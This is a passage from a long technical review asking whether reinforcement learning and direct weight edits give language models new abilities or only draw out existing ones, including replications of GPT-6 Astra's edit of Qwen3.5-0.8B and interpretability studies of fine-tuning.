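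Rulin Shao and colleagues went further in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by rewarding answers at random. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on correctness. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, cites the result as a case of a small signal amplifying behaviour the model had already learned.

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so their effects on the weights should cancel out. Shao and colleagues traced the remaining effect to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The limit is relative to the token's current probability, so it restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. Over many updates, the model drifts towards whatever it already tended to do. Qwen tended to work through problems by writing Python code. It could not run the code,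 but its answers were more often correct when they included it. During training with random rewards, the share of its answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90%.

Models from other families, including Llama and OLMo, gained little or nothing from random rewards, and some got worse, because the behaviors they had already learned did not happen to be useful. The result is therefore stronger evidence about Qwen than about reinforcement learning in general.

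Leaked test problems are another reason to be careful with results from Qwen. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. It completed more than half of the problems word for word, while a Llama model of similar size completed about 4%. Qwen could not do this for any of the problems published after its release. The team then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training with correct marks steadily improved the model on these problems, but training with random or wrong marks did not.

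This removes the most striking evidence for pure selection, but Yue and colleagues' comparison still stands because it covered several kinds of task and also included a Llama model. This result also shows that accurate marks have an effect that random marks cannot have, but it doesn't show whether that effect is a new ability.

### Getting more from the base model without training

If reinforcement learning only makes good answers more probable, a better way of sampling from the base model should do nearly as well. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). They took the probability the base model gives each complete answer, raised it to a power such as 4, and rescaled the results to add up to 1, which makes likely answers much more likely. The method uses no checker and no training data.

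The method sharpens the probabilities of complete answers, whereas the common practice is to sharpen each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a model begins with approach A 40% of the time and then always finishes in the same way. It begins with approach B 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among three endings, so each complete answer using B has a probability of 20%. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives A a 57% share. Doing the same one token at a time gives A only 31%, because B is the more likely opening and squaring increases its lead. Sharpening complete answers therefore favours openings that lead to one highly probable ending over those that lead to several less probable ones.

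Nobody can list all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point onwards, and accepts or rejects the change depending on how probable each version is. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method scored 74.8% on MATH500, compared with 78.5% for the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, it scored 57.3%, against 53.7% for the trained model. Its answers were also more varied than the trained model's, so it did better when allowed many attempts.

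This is better evidence for selection than random marks, because the method uses only the base model's own probabilities. However, the model has to write several times as much text when answering. The comparison also covers problems that the base model already solved fairly often, where one would expect selection to work.

### Longer training

*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, examined whether reinforcement learning had not been run for long enough. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept the penalty for drifting from a reference model, but occasionally replaced the reference with the current model. In the formula above, each replacement supplies a new π₀, so the gains can multiply.

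On some tasks, mainly logic puzzles, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed no matter how many answers the team sampled. But on some mathematics tasks, the range of solvable problems shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model already did best on those tasks, so training had fewer solvable problems to add and more that it could lose.

DeepSeek had already fine-tuned the starting model on solutions written by R1, so it was not a base model. The result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting point on unfamiliar tasks, but it cannot show how much pretraining contributed to the difference.

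### Combining known skills

Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to know what a model could do before reinforcement learning. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing simple operations on strings of letters and giving them meaningless names, so that no model could have learned them in pretraining. They taught a Llama model each operation with supervised training, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one operation to the result of another.

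The model learned to combine operations, including in longer chains than it had practised. Neither reinforcement learning on single operations nor supervised training on the combined problems produced this ability. The ability also carried over to a different kind of puzzle if the model already had the basic skills for it. The researchers knew the model had the basic skills because they had taught it those skills, and they knew its earlier training had not included the combinations.

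In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) uses such results to argue that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how often the starting model produces complete correct solutions and whether it can perform each necessary step separately. If the model often produces correct solutions and can do every step, reinforcement learning makes its existing solutions more reliable. If it can do the steps but hardly ever combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to do so. If it can't do some of the steps, it needs other training first.

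Qu tested this with artificial combination tasks on three small language models. Some versions of the models performed every step reliably but did not improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training and so never earned a reward. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations, they occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then improved them a lot.

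Training on basic skills helps less when a new task includes a step the model has never practised. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained on basic skills for sorting data along one dimension. The models then had to build KD-trees, which organise points in several dimensions by splitting them along one dimension at a time. They had never practised that splitting step. Training on the basic skills helped only slightly, while fine-tuning on KD-tree building itself helped much more.

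These studies are reasonably consistent with each other. Reinforcement learning can produce combinations of steps that the model did not previously use, as long as the model knows the individual steps and sometimes succeeds by chance. But the studies all use artificial tasks, and nobody knows how much of real mathematics or programming consists of recombining a fixed set of steps.

### Varying each stage of training

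Researchers usually work with base models whose pretraining data is unknown. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which the team controlled the data at all three stages. They generated word problems from known arithmetic operations, so they could choose which operations, settings and lengths appeared at each.

Reinforcement learning raised pass@128, a sign of new ability by Yue and colleagues' standard, only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were slightly beyond what the model could reliably do. Problems that were too easy only made the model more reliable, and ones that were too hard gave it no signal to learn from. The model could solve familiar problems in a less familiar setting only if it had seen that setting in pretraining, though a few examples were enough. With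 a fixed amount of computation, using part of it for midtraining gave better results than using it all for reinforcement learning.

Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence in ordinary models. They gave a Qwen and a Llama model the same reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle, and Qwen improved far more. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its work, go back after a mistake and set smaller goals, while Llama rarely did. When the team first fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples reached wrong answers. So Llama had improved less because it lacked these habits, which a small dataset could teach.

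The order of the training stages may also explain some of the disagreement. Qu describes a study by Bansal and colleagues (2026), who applied reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pretraining. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k at larger k. When they did supervised fine-tuning first, as is usual, reinforcement learning mostly made the models more consistent. The supervised stage may therefore cause some of the narrowing attributed to reinforcement learning.

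*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* proposes using this sensitivity to difficulty by training on a planned sequence of problems. Each stage should bring harder problems just within reach, so that the model starts to earn rewards on them. The paper accepts Yue and colleagues' criterion that a model's range has grown only if it solves problems after training that the base model misses with the same large number of samples.

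### Is one success in a million samples an ability?

A language model gives every possible token at least some probability, so with unlimited samples any base model would eventually write any proof, as would a network with random weights. Saying that a base model "could have found" an answer is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of samples. Finding no correct answer in 1,024 samples is only weak evidence that the model can't produce one, because its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence).

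The length of a solution also affects whether training appears to add an ability or select an existing one. If a solution has ten steps and a model gets each step right a quarter of the time, it will produce a complete solution about once in a million samples. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem 35% of the time. Someone who had drawn a few million samples before training would say that training only selected an existing solution.

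Suppose instead that the solution has 40 steps. Before training, the model would need about 10²⁴ samples to find it, far more than anyone can draw. After training, it succeeds 1.5% of the time. The same person would now say that training had added an ability, although the model improved in the same way in both cases. Much of the dispute over selection and addition may arise because training that makes each step more reliable looks like selection on short problems and like a new ability on long ones.

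Rare successes are useful only if someone can recognise them. A programmer with a good set of tests, or a mathematician with software that checks proofs, can run a model many times and keep the one answer that works. If each attempt costs a cent, a million attempts cost $10,000, which is too expensive for a school exercise but cheap for an important theorem or a serious cyberattack. A patient asking about symptoms has no such checker, so a correct diagnosis that turns up once in a thousand answers doesn't help them.

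Pass@k with a large k sensibly measures what a determined user who can check answers could get from a model. It poorly describes what the model can do for anyone else, because people mostly want a model to be right reliably. Pass@k also helps show where an answer came from. Picking out one answer in a million takes about 20 bits of information, so if a base model finds a long proof once in a million samples, nearly all of the proof came from its weights. *Steering Out of the Loop* (Yang, Wang and Bai, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a direct edit of a model's weights.

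### How large later training has become

Most of the experiments above used models with at most a few tens of billions of weights, and much smaller training runs than those of the leading companies. InstructGPT's later training took under 2% as much computation as its pretraining. The share has since grown. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% as much computation as pretraining GPT-4o. It adds that reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining grew four- to fivefold a year. From a starting share of 10%, one tenfold increase would make reasoning training about as large as pretraining, so growth at that pace could not last long.

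It is no longer safe to assume that later training uses little computation, though public figures from 2025 vary widely. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much computation as pretraining. In December, DeepSeek reported that the later training of its V3.2 model cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. No leading laboratory appears to have published such a breakdown for its 2026 models.

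Reinforcement learning may still add little information, since each attempt at a problem yields only about one bit. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning cut the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. But the total can be substantial over many attempts. Ten million attempts could supply ten million bits, about the length of the programs with which Vergara-Browne and colleagues got their best instruction-following scores.

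### Loss and capability at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's pretraining loss figures, published in November 2026, let readers see how much models improved while their ability to predict text stayed the same. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, replied with his company's figures (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). The table lists the losses and each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The values come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's charts. The two companies measure loss on different text, so loss comparisons are meaningful only within a company.

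| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

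Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from the same data that OpenAI's base models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. The timing fits an industry-wide trend reported in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which found that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning.

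These figures show that later training does more than polish a model's answers, but not whether it adds ability. Training could also raise a benchmark score by making the model reliably give correct answers that it previously gave only rarely. Part of the gain also comes from extra computation, because reasoning models write at length before they answer. To separate these effects, researchers would have to draw many answers from the base model behind o3, which OpenAI has not released.

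Base models have been improving quickly again since early 2026, after a period from 2023 to 2025 when loss barely moved while capability scores rose. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's code. If that is an average per token in natural logarithms, as Raschka explains the measure, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 47%, up from about 40% for GPT-4o. Cotra and Denain estimate that loss has been falling at four to ten times its earlier rate, but they saw no matching speed-up in capability scores.

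OpenAI measured loss only on code, and recent models train on more code than earlier ones, so the philosopher Toby Ord and others have questioned how general the improvement is. Ivanov checked this for openly published models by measuring loss on web text, code and a mixed collection. The choice of text made little difference to the earlier result, a rise of 6.9 points a year at a fixed level of text prediction, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall.

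## What did GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model bring out?

On 2 November 2026, four researchers at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved another AI model's mathematics by editing its weights directly. The other model was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 0.8 billion weights. The researchers gave Astra access to these weights and asked it to make the model better at mathematics. Astra could not use gradients, so it could not train the model in the usual way. It changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total, and the model's score on MATH500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The team uses the term "weight-space programming" for a general-purpose language model reading and writing another network's weights. Within weeks, other researchers had rerun the edit and compared it with ways of getting the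 same gain that needed fewer resources.

### Answers that never ended

Qwen3.5-0.8B can answer directly or in thinking mode, in which it first reasons at length. In thinking mode it tends to get stuck repeating phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it reaches the token limit. In these tests, 93% of its MATH500 responses reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) reran the unedited model and found that every response it finished was correct. The starting score of about 7% therefore almost entirely reflected how often the model finished. It was a poor measure of how much mathematics the model knew, although the problems it finished were probably the easier ones. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit to 81,920 tokens, only one of 454 cut-off responses finished.

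Finding the edit took much more work than its size suggests. Astra could request 50 runs of the small model, each on up to hundreds of practice problems. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Astra used 158 conversational turns and 80 runs of Python code over 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting out a service failure. The prompt also included a hint, mentioning looping as a possible problem but not how to fix it, according to *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Zhi Wang and colleagues, 2026).

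### The rank-one change

Astra wrote short pairs of texts, with and without repetition, and used them to compute a direction u in the model's internal state that marks looping. It then edited the MLP output matrices of layers 15 and 19. Each column of such a matrix contains the 1,024 numbers that one neuron adds to the internal state when it is active. Astra changed 64 columns in each layer, replacing each column w with

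w′ = w − 6(u · w)u,

where u has length 1 and u · w measures how far the column points along u. Suppose that the state had only two dimensions, u was (1, 0) and a column was (0.2, 0.7). The new column would be (−1.0, 0.7). The part along u has been multiplied by −5, and the rest is unchanged. Syed measured how strongly these neurons push along u and found the push 40% to 56% larger in looping text than in text that finishes. The reversed push is therefore strongest when the model is looping.

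The change has rank one because every column changes along the same line. Anyone who has the original model can rebuild the edit from two directions, two lists of columns and the number 6. At 16 bits per number, the two directions take about 33,000 bits to store.

Zhi Wang and colleagues showed that the edit is equivalent to activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's internal state in a chosen direction while it runs. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the announcement blurs the distinction between this experiment, in which Astra wrote Python programs, and others in which it read raw weights as text. These objections concern how Astra found the edit and do not affect the higher score.

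The edited model also rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, and the share of MATH500 responses that hit the limit fell to 33%. Takehi and colleagues wrote that stopping the loops lets the model finish answers it could already work out. They gave Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, and Gemma's score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. But Maier (2026) pointed out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Takehi and colleagues did not compare the edit with simpler ways to stop loops, such as different sampling settings.

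### Turning thinking off

Yang and colleagues rebuilt the edit exactly and found that it raised the model's MATH500 score from 7.6% to 51.7%. When they instead switched off thinking mode in the unedited model, it scored 48.6%. Switching off thinking mode therefore recovers 93% of the gain without changing the weights, and takes only a few bits to specify.

They also tested whether the edited model could solve problems that the original could not. Comparing pass@k directly would be misleading, because on many problems the original never finishes a response, however many it generates. Their beyond-reach test starts with the always-looping problems, on which all four of the original's responses hit the limit. MATH500 has 426 of these. The original then attempts each one 32 times, four times under each of eight changes to how it generates text. Two changes turn thinking off, with different token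 limits. Two cut thinking short, either after a fixed length or when a program detects a loop. One raises the temperature, which makes sampling more random. The last three are making the end-of-thinking marker more probable, penalising repetition, and asking the model in the prompt not to repeat itself. A problem is within reach if any of the 32 attempts finishes with the right answer.

| | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
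|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.6% | 13.7% | 40.7% |
| Edited model | 51.7% | 67.6% | 62.4% |
| Share of gain recovered by turning thinking off | 93% | 82% | 56% |
| Edited model's correct answers on always-looping problems that lie within reach | 97.7% | 99.3% | 87.5% |
| Edited model's lead over the best generation change, one response each | 3.1 points | 9.3 points | 8.6 points |

MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with about ten options each, and the 87.5% is corrected for lucky guesses.

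Yang and colleagues' controls show that the 97.7% does not prove that the edit taught the model nothing new. They distilled a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, into three copies of the small one by fine-tuning them on its correct solutions to 3,159 training problems. These copies had a stronger teacher, so they may have learned something new. Yet on MATH500, between 97.2% and 97.4% of their correct answers on always-looping problems also lay within reach. We would therefore expect a high share whether or not an intervention had taught the model a little.

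The more informative measure counts solved problems outside that reach, and by that measure sampling the unedited model with thinking off worked better than the edit. MATH500 had 101 such problems. With 32 attempts at each, the edited model solved 36, while the unedited model, with 32 fresh attempts, solved 55. GSM8K also had 101, of which the edited model solved 41 and the unedited model 59. When the team allowed each model the same number of finished responses, the edited model still solved 21 fewer on MATH500 (95% interval: 9 to 33) and 18 fewer on GSM8K (7 to 30).

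The distilled copies also show how sensitive this count is. On GSM8K, they solved 13 more of the problems beyond reach than the unedited model did with thinking off, so the count can detect what a stronger teacher adds there. On MATH500, they solved no more of them than it did, so the count could miss an addition as large as distillation's. On MMLU-Pro mathematics, the count can only show that the edit added correct answers to at most 8 of the 185 questions beyond reach. A lower total on the other tests doesn't rule out a few additions either, since two models can solve different problems.

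### What the edited model does better

The edited model is the better choice for someone who wants a single answer. Yang and colleagues counted every unfinished response as wrong and found that one response from the edited model was right more often than one response under the best of the eight changes, by 3.1 to 9.3 points across three tests. The smallest lead, on MATH500, is about the size of the difference between separate runs of the same edited model, which have scored from 48.1% to 51.7%. Variation between runs is less likely to explain the leads on the other two tests.

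The edited model is this reliable partly because it writes more. On MATH500 it uses 2.6 times as many tokens as the original with thinking off, and on GSM8K it uses 7.8 times as many. The original can answer four times and take a majority vote without using more tokens than the edited model. Voting scored 56.1% on MATH500, above the edited model's 51.7%, and tied with it on GSM8K.

MMLU-Pro mathematics provides the strongest evidence for the edit. Turning thinking off recovered only 56% of the gain there, or 77% if unfinished responses count as wrong, and the edited model beat voting by at least 5.5 points. But on problems that the original model sometimes finished, the edited model's newly finished responses were right 84.6% of the time, 5.5 points less often than the original's finished responses. None of the eight changes matched the edit's combination of more finished responses and slightly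 lower quality on this test.

If the edit helps mainly by getting the model to finish its responses, it should help little where the finished answers are often wrong. Yang and colleagues tested it on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions on which the original model is right in 48.7% of the responses it finishes. The edit raised the model's score by only 3.5 points, and a higher temperature alone raised it by 2.0.

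### An edit from ordinary training

Syed asked what a frontier model contributes that ordinary training does not. To make the training data, Syed had Qwen3.5-0.8B answer each of 7,498 training problems several times with thinking off, kept 7,111 correct solutions, and reformatted them as finished thinking. Unlike the s1 and LIMO data, this data contained nothing from a stronger model. Syed then summed the size of each weight's gradient over a sample of the data and trained only the weights with the largest totals.

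Training 140 weights raised the MATH500 score from 15.4% to 39.0% with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The starting score isn't comparable with the MIT team's, because Syed left out a penalty on repeated tokens that they had used. Only one or two of the 500 responses finished, so nearly all of the right answers appeared in unfinished thinking. Training 1,398 weights gave 42.9%, and 50 examples were enough to reach about 40% with an edit of that size. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave only 16.3%. But training 139,750 random weights, roughly as many as Astra changed, gave 43.4%, so Astra's edit was not especially small for this fault.

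There is little sign that the 140 weights, or the thousand, contain any mathematics. With thinking off and the same limit, the unedited model scored 41.0% and the trained models scored between 40.2% and 41.4%, so training made no difference once looping was removed. Syed also found that much of the edit acts like a bias, a fixed vector that many networks add in each layer but this model lacks. Most of the 1,398 weights control what four nearly constant internal signals write into the first three layers, so changing them has almost the same effect as adding a fixed vector to each. A version in which Syed trained only the columns for those four signals scored about the same on 96 problems as the unedited model with three fixed vectors added.

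The gradient edits work differently from Astra's. The median response took fewer than 1,200 tokens with Syed's 1,398-weight edit and 23,000 with Astra's. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%, but at 32,768 Astra's scored higher, 52.1% to 45.7%. Adding the 139,750-weight edit at half strength to Astra's gave a score of 62.2% and used about half as many tokens as Astra's alone. Syed chose half strength after seeing the MATH500 scores for three strengths, though quarter strength did nearly as well at 59.8%.

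Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the model's reasoning and that the gradient edit then makes it stop in time. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that Astra's edit may not improve reasoning, because on problems that both models finished, the edited model was no more accurate than the original when the original kept thinking at a higher temperature or had its thinking cut short. Long thinking that ends before the limit could explain the 62.2% without any new skill, but Syed did not test whether the combined model solves problems that the original cannot.

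### Other editors, other weights

Kundu repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using a prompt that did not mention looping. It did better than Astra, especially with few runs of the small model:

| Practice runs allowed | MATH500 after Astra's edit | MATH500 after Claude's edit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.3% | 51.4% |
| 25 | 14.1% | 55.2% |
| 50 | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Each score comes from a single attempt, and Claude also received summaries of the model's internal activity that Astra may not have had. The table is therefore weak evidence about which is the better editor.

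Claude found the same fault but fixed it in a different place. Its best edit changed 6,144 weights near the model's output. The edit made "Wait" less probable and the end-of-thinking marker more probable, and it multiplied every token's score by 0.68 before the model turned the scores into probabilities. Shrinking the scores has the same effect as raising the temperature from 0.6 to about 0.88 and strengthening the penalty on repetition. Kundu tested the shrinking separately and found that it accounted for 28% of the gain on MATH500 and 94% of the gain on IFEval. Much of the apparent improvement in instruction following was therefore equivalent to a change in sampling settings. Neither Claude nor Astra could improve Gemma.

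Yang and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 make edits. Both edits did worse than turning thinking off. On the MATH500 problems that always led to looping, the original model could also produce over 99% of the edited models' correct answers. Evidently, many different changes can stop the loops, and the models then do much the same mathematics.

The method has done much less for models without such an obvious fault. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Astra made 16 further attempts on two Qwen models. Three attempts to improve the small model's mathematics gained 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 points, and the first changed only 1,023 weights. The 9-billion-weight model already scored 97.7% on MATH500 and gained nothing on that test, though it improved by 3 points on a set of college science problems. In six of the 16 attempts, Astra kept the original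 weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several frontier models on 42 such tasks and concluded that these models can write small control networks but cannot yet patch language models.

### A model that edits itself

In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-0.8B to edit its own weights. They gave the model a list of its weight matrices and some of their values. It proposed a change, then attempted practice problems with the change in place. A fixed program kept the edit if the practice score rose, and the edited model proposed the next one. The best results were 62.2% on GSM8K, up from 11.8%, and 32.2% on MATH500, up from 7.0%. A single edit to 16 numbers was enough to reach 24.2% on MATH500.

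The model showed almost no understanding of what it was doing. When the list ran in layer order, 62% of its valid edits were in layer 0, the first entry. In its most successful first-round edit, it said it was undoing a multiplication by −1.9795 and then multiplied by that number again. Its whole explanation for another edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from the end of a response to a practice problem. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that an edit which raises a score may come from search rather than understanding, and search accounted for most of the improvement here. With the list in random order, self-editing reached 31.9% on GSM8K, while edits drawn at random and filtered by the same program reached 32.8%. On MATH500, random edits reached 13.6% with about 70% more attempts, against 17.3% for self-editing. The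 best scores also make the method look more effective than it was, since runs that the team had picked in advance gained on average 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH500.

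## What changes inside the network during a small adaptation?

Astra's edit of Qwen was small enough for other researchers to work out what it did, but ordinary training usually changes far more weights. To find out whether such training reused an old ability or built a new one, researchers look for the base model's mechanisms in the adapted model and test whether they still do the same job.

### Ways of looking inside

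As a model processes text, its layers compute a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Unlike the weights, activations change with the input. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later layers take that total as input. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which carry different information from one token to another.

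A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads, that together produce a particular behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling parts of it, or by replacing their activations with ones from another input, and checking how the output changes.

Probing means training a small classifier to predict some property from the activations, such as how many times a letter has appeared. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a successful probe shows the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

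Activation steering tests more directly whether a model uses a particular vector. Researchers add the vector to the residual stream and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Astra's edit was equivalent to this. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), adding or subtracting such vectors changed reasoning habits such as testing examples and estimating uncertainty in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

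### A thin change over an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, built small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They wrote some abilities directly into the weights and taught others by pretraining on strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar. One task was to count how often a given letter occurred. In one version, almost all the counting examples were for a's, and only one in a thousand was for b's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings in which b always occurred exactly once more than a. The model could get these examples right by learning to count b's, or by counting a's and adding one.

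The fine-tuned model used the shortcut and failed on strings without the pattern. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, and they found that the old ability was still present underneath it. When they removed 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count a's again but got worse at its new task. A simple probe could also recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations. Both results were clearest after fine-tuning with a low learning rate.

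They also trained the models back to their original task of counting a's. The models relearned it within 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included plenty of practice with b's, but took about 3,000 steps if it had included hardly any. A comparison model that had learned to count b's in pretraining needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a's. The models with hardly any practice on b's, which give the clearest evidence of a wrapper, were therefore only modestly faster than the comparison model.

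A test on short children's stories gave a similar result. The team pretrained models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. In one model, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%. Retraining raised it to 56% after 30 steps and 69% after 300. A control model with no twists in its pretraining data also started at 12%, but reached only 31% and 44% at the same points. Four of the six fine-tuned models still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before retraining, so their fine-tuning had not fully suppressed the feature.

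The counting experiments favoured reuse because the team had put a shortcut based on the old ability into the fine-tuning data. When the shortcut worked only some of the time and the learning rate was higher, the model learned to count b's properly, although it had little earlier training on this. So fine-tuning can build a new ability when the old ones don't fit the data well enough.

### The same circuit, with more heads

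In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's language model Llama-7B on prompts that list seven objects in lettered boxes ("The apple is in Box F", and so on). Each prompt ends with a phrase such as "Box F contains the", which the model has to complete with "apple". Two versions of Llama fine-tuned on arithmetic were much better at this than the original, although their fine-tuning had nothing to do with boxes.

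To find the circuit in the original Llama, the team ran the model on one prompt and replaced the signal that one attention head sends to another with the signal from a scrambled prompt. If the right answer became much less probable, that connection mattered. Dropping heads that contributed almost nothing left a circuit of 72 heads. The team then tested the same 72 heads in each model, with the output of each head outside the circuit fixed at its average.

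| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, the 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored 1% or less, so the match is not an accident.

The same heads could still do a different job after fine-tuning, so Prakash and colleagues checked what information they carried. Suppose one prompt asks about the first box in its list and another asks about the third. If the team copies certain heads' activations from the second prompt into the first, the model names the third object in the first prompt's list. Those heads must carry the object's position, not its name or the letter of its box. Other heads then fetch the word at that position. The heads had these roles in all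 four models.

Copying the output of the fetching heads from an arithmetic-tuned model into the original Llama raised its accuracy to that of the tuned model. This could work only if the two models represent the information in compatible ways.

This is strong evidence that fine-tuning kept the original method, but weaker evidence that it added nothing. The 72 heads retained 89% of Goat's accuracy, but they account for only seven of the 16 points Goat gained over the original Llama. When the team searched the arithmetic-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included roughly all of the original ones, and the extra heads did the same jobs. The tests also left every MLP layer switched on, so any improvement in those layers would have raised the circuit's measured accuracy.

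### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning, which in their usage includes training on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning had changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 14% had changed.

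The team then repeated two of the training runs with all the other weights frozen from the start. The resulting models did at least as well as the originals, and more than 90% of their weights had the same values as in the originals. But the team had to complete a full run first to find out which weights to train.

A small share of the weights can still be a very large number. In one model with 70 billion weights, 4.8% changed, or about 3.4 billion. The changes were spread over nearly every weight matrix and, unlike LoRA's, were not low-rank. The count also depends on precision. It excludes differences of up to 0.00001, and the models store their weights in a 16-bit format in which a value near 0.01 can move only in steps of about 0.00006, so rounding hides many smaller changes.

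Few weights change when the training text is already close to the model's own, even without reinforcement learning, so that method isn't the direct cause of the sparsity. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same. When they trained on preference pairs unlike anything the model would write, only about 7% stayed the same. Sparse changes are what we would expect if reinforcement learning mostly amplifies existing behaviour, but billions of weights still change, and those could easily encode something new. The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to the size of the effect, since the edits of Qwen raised its scores a great deal with far fewer changes.

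### Steering a base model towards reasoning

If reinforcement learning only teaches a model when to use skills it already has, then triggering those skills at the right times should make the base model reason well. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models.

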